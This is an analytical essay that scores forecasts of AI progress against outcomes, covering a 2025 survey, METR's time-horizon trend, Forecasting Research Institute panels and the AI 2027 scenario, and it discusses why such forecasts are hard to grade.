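Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the answers of 421 people who took an online survey run by AI Digest. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
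|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Several dozen respondents explained their answers, and their knowledge of the industry sometimes misled them. On Cybench, some expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because evidence of hacking skill would bring more scrutiny. Others didn't extend the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores would rise quickly because companies were training their models to do well on it. Epoch AI considers that argument broadly right, but the forecast was still too high.

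Respondents did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4x, and revenue actually grew 4.8x. The out-of-date starting value made the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.36, and the low growth rate by a further factor of 1.40. With the correct starting value and the same growth rate, the forecast would have been almost $22 billion.

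### METR's 2025 line against the models of 2026

A trend line is easier to score than a survey because it gives an exact value for any date. The March 2025 version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and a doubling time of about seven months. The next table extends the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to three later models. The last column uses the 143-day doubling time that METR measured for models from 2024.

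| Model | METR's measurement | Line with a seven-month doubling | Line with a 143-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 2.0 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 2.6 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 3.5 hours | 7.0 hours |

The seven-month line gives less than a quarter of the measured value for Claude Opus 4.6 and about half of 5.3 hours, the lower end of METR's interval. It would not have reached 12 hours until about May 2027, so the model arrived about 15 months earlier than the line predicted. The 143-day line is also too low in every row, but by less.

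Changes in how METR measures the horizon explain only part of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The Claude Opus 4.5 figure and the trend line both come from the old set of tasks. Even after the full 20% cut from METR's March 2026 correction, that figure would be nearly twice the predicted value. On private tasks alone, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 7.2 hours, almost three times the prediction.

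Updating the starting value would have made the forecast more accurate, even with the same slope. Starting from o3, which had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, only ten weeks before Opus 4.6, it gives 6.1 hours, which is still too low by a factor of two.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she raised her forecast because she judged that progress might have sped up. She put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at around 40 hours.

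Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra wrote that her median was already much too low and that she now expected more than 100 hours. Extrapolating from the new measurement to the end of 2026 gives about 35 hours with a seven-month doubling time and about 78 with a four-month doubling time. Her January adjustment had added only a few hours, while the new measurement nearly doubled the forecast at the same assumed growth rate.

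The same method has worked better for the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cotra started from the top score of 154, extended its growth of 15.5 points a year, and predicted 169 for the end of 2026. At Epoch AI's later estimate of 14 points a year, the top score would be about 168. Cotra's growth rate came from the period after progress sped up in 2024, whereas METR's full record also covers earlier years.

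### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025. By the time the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

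The panel was too pessimistic, but the size of its error is uncertain. The benchmark's problems change over time, and later sets may be harder. A reader noted under the post that GPT-5.2's score came from solving five of 15 problems. When the panel made its forecasts, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 58%. The question also counts the best score by any model, which favours lucky results.

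Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also asked the panel for a forecast that is easier to compare with a trend: the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey launched on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

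Extending the latest value of 1.5 hours to the end of the year with METR's original seven-month doubling time gives 3.4 hours, the same as the experts' median. That extrapolation uses no other knowledge of the industry. A four-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours.

For later years, experts and superforecasters expected much slower progress than the trend implied. The median expert gave even odds that a model would succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Even if task length doubled only every seven months from Mythos's result, it would reach eight hours in February 2027. It is too early to score these forecasts, but they differ enough from the trend to be a useful test.

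Subject expertise doesn't seem to have given forecasters a general advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall, although the questions covered subjects such as climate change and pandemics as well as AI.

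### A detailed scenario

The best-known forecast built from detailed assumptions is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. It described how companies would expand their compute and use AI to speed up their own research, leading to superintelligence in 2027. A later self-assessment, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

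The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, while the scenario predicted that a leading company would reach that value in June. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

The authors got 65% by averaging within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The score for time horizons also depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the authors' model, but 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory on their published graph, which contained an error.

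Missing data also affects the grade. The AI Futures Project thinks, with great uncertainty, that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used two and a half times as much compute as GPT-4.5, which would give the prediction about the largest training run a better score.

At the scenario's pace, the 80% time horizon would be about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. METR's March 2025 line gives about 1.5 hours for the same date, if 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, as they were then. If the 3.1-hour horizon from May doubled every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of the year. That is eight times the line's prediction and a tenth of the scenario's, so on a logarithmic scale the two forecasts would be wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions.

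The authors use the grade to adjust their later dates. At 65% of the predicted pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than falling within 2027. They also expect compute and research staff to grow more slowly, which shifts the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. The first adjustment relies on the record so far, while the second requires a forecast of compute and staff growth.

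### How forecast dates can move later while scores rise

AI models kept improving through 2025, yet FutureSearch reports that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland pushed back their dates for advanced AI during that year, then brought them forward in early 2026.

A forecaster who had predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified would treat 74.5% as a reason to move her dates later, even though it was a new record. She may also decide that a given score means less than she had thought. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, software developers took longer when they could use AI, and the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research. A comment on Second Thoughts, apparently from one of AI 2027's graders, attributes the scenario's poor score on research speed more to this lower starting estimate than to a slower rate of improvement.

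A forecaster's predicted date can move later even if she learns nothing new about AI. Suppose she thinks a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving each year. Her median wait is then about 6.6 years. If a year passes without the milestone, her median wait is still about 6.6 years, so her median date has moved a year later.

In 2026, new data reversed the shift toward later dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new task suite and results from newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6. He defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates again.

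### Why the record is hard to score

Forecasts often become famous because they turned out well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who didn't check the date on Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", could take it for a somewhat garbled history of the following four years. That is impressive, but if a thousand people write scenarios and each has a 1% chance of looking this accurate, about ten will look prescient by luck, and readers are unlikely to hear about most of the others.

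The State of AI Report avoids this problem by publishing grades for all 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. It graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. But its authors chose the questions, so the 48% success rate means little unless readers know how difficult those questions were.

The choice of questions also affected Cotra's later scores. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she reviewed ten tasks she had made forecasts about in January and estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. Several AI systems had already earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but none was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. She notes that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

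Few long-range forecasts can be compared with outcomes. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits it with anticipating the current boom but describes its central date, in the 2050s, as no longer plausible. The 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. A 2026 scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness*, rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade.

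Even recent forecasts can be hard to settle. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) addresses when AI will match the best human forecasters. Nate Silver had predicted this would take 10 to 15 years, while Tyler Cowen had predicted one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute claimed in July 2026 that AI had reached parity with superforecasters on its benchmark, which would mean Cowen was right. But *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that the benchmark's market questions come with the current market price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than that price, and none reliably beat it.

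Scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey also tend to rise together, so five accurate forecasts may be closer to one independent success than to five. The possible error also shrinks as scores approach a test's maximum of 100%. METR's time horizon has no maximum, but METR has few hard tasks to measure it with. The suite had 19 software-engineering tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra's 24-hour forecast and her later estimate of more than 100 hours are both beyond what METR can measure reliably with those tasks, so METR would need longer ones to tell which was closer.
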